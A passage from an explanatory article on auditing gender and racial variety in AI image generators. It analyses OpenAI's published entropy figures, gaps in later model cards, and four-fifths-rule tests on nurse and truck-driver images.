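The auditor still has to choose the reference population. Jung and colleagues suggest using either a set of faces balanced by race, gender and age or official statistics, and varying the choice with the prompt. For example, they wouldn't penalise a model for drawing only men when a user asks for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup.

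### What developers publish

In March 2025, OpenAI published figures on demographic variety for the image generator in GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares it with DALL·E 3 on neutral prompts, which ask either for one person, such as "a doctor", or for a group, such as three construction workers. These are the results for one person:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
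| Women | 14% | 21% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White figures | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one racial group in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Entropy measures how evenly the figures are spread across groups. It is −Σ *s* × log₂ *s*, where *s* is each group's share of the figures. For two groups, it is 0 if every figure belongs to one group and 1 if the groups are equal.

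A single set of images with 79% men would have an entropy of 0.74, much higher than the 0.27 in the table. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. Most prompts were far more one-sided than the overall split, and 54% gave only one gender in 20 tries.

The share of prompts whose images show more than one gender does not measure the size of the minority. A prompt that gives one woman and 19 men counts the same as one that gives ten of each. If 2% of a generator's truck drivers were women, as in the publisher's audit, about a third of sets of 20 images would still include both genders.

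Entropy is highest when shares are equal, so aiming for higher entropy means aiming for an even split. OpenAI says its data don't imply a single correct balance, yet it plans to use higher entropy as a key measure of progress. A set of nurse images that matched the workforce would score 0.56 and an evenly split set would score 1, so raising the score above 0.56 would move the images away from the workforce's actual shares.

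A rise in entropy can also hide a drop in one group's share. The entropy for race rose from 0.13 to 0.36, while the share of East Asian figures fell from 7% to 2%. The share of Southeast Asian figures was 0% for both models.

The addendum includes a separate check for the kind of error that Gemini made in 2024. For prompts with a definite historical or demographic answer, such as "the founding fathers", GPT-4o's images matched the expected attributes 97% of the time and DALL·E 3's 92%. But OpenAI gives no margins of error for any of these results and sets no pass mark. In the survey's terms, this is at most target fairness.

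OpenAI's more recent system cards leave out demographic variety. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* concentrate on how well the company's safeguards block images that break its rules. Other developers' cards omit it too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) gives people's ratings of image quality and lists safety policies. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) and *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) cover raters' preferences and tests for harmful content.

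OpenAI used an exact significance test to compare the safety results of versions 2.5 and 2.0, and Google DeepMind gives a margin of error with each quality rating. Both companies therefore have the statistical skill to report the missing figures for women's share of nurse and truck-driver images in the same way.

Customers therefore have to do much of this work themselves. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a guide to the image model sold by Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to define and measure effectiveness for their own use. It also warns that the model lacks information about real demographic distributions, such as the demographics of French Foreign Legion soldiers in the 1960s. A customer who wants images that match a workforce can't assume the model has the right figures.

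### The four-fifths rule on the same counts

The next table shows the two-sided share ratio and the baseline-adjusted ratio, with the workforce as the baseline, for the publisher's corrected shares. The last two rows are further invented results for comparison.

| Images | Publisher's audit | Share ratio | Baseline-adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: 90% women in 2,000 | Pass | 0.11, fail | 0.74, fail |
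| Truck drivers: 2% women in 2,000 | Fail | 0.02, fail | 0.23, fail |
| Nurses: 50% women in 2,000 | Fail | 1.00, pass | 0.15, fail |
| Truck drivers: 8 women in 100 | Undecided | 0.09, fail | 1.00, pass |

All three methods fail the audited truck drivers. A shortage this large would be hard to miss.

The evenly split nurse images pass on the share ratio, which compares women's share with men's, but fail the audit, which compares women's share of the images with their share of the workforce. The truck-driver images match the workforce exactly, with eight women among 100 drivers, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 15.2%, so the publisher's rule requires more images before they can pass.

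The audited nurses are the closest case. They fail the baseline-adjusted four-fifths test if more than 89.3% are women, and the corrected share is 90.0%. With the classifier's uncorrected share of 88.3%, the ratio would have been 0.89 and they would have passed. The classifier's small error is enough to change the four-fifths result, but the nurses pass the audit with or without the correction.

In a class of 30, 89.3% women means an average of 3.2 male nurses, and 90.0% means 3.0. The publisher can explain why it accepts that difference, but its verdict still depends on the band it chose. If it had allowed only 2 points either side of the workforce's share of women, the upper limit would have been 89%. The interval of 88.1% to 91.9% would have crossed that limit, and the result for nurses would have been undecided instead of a pass.
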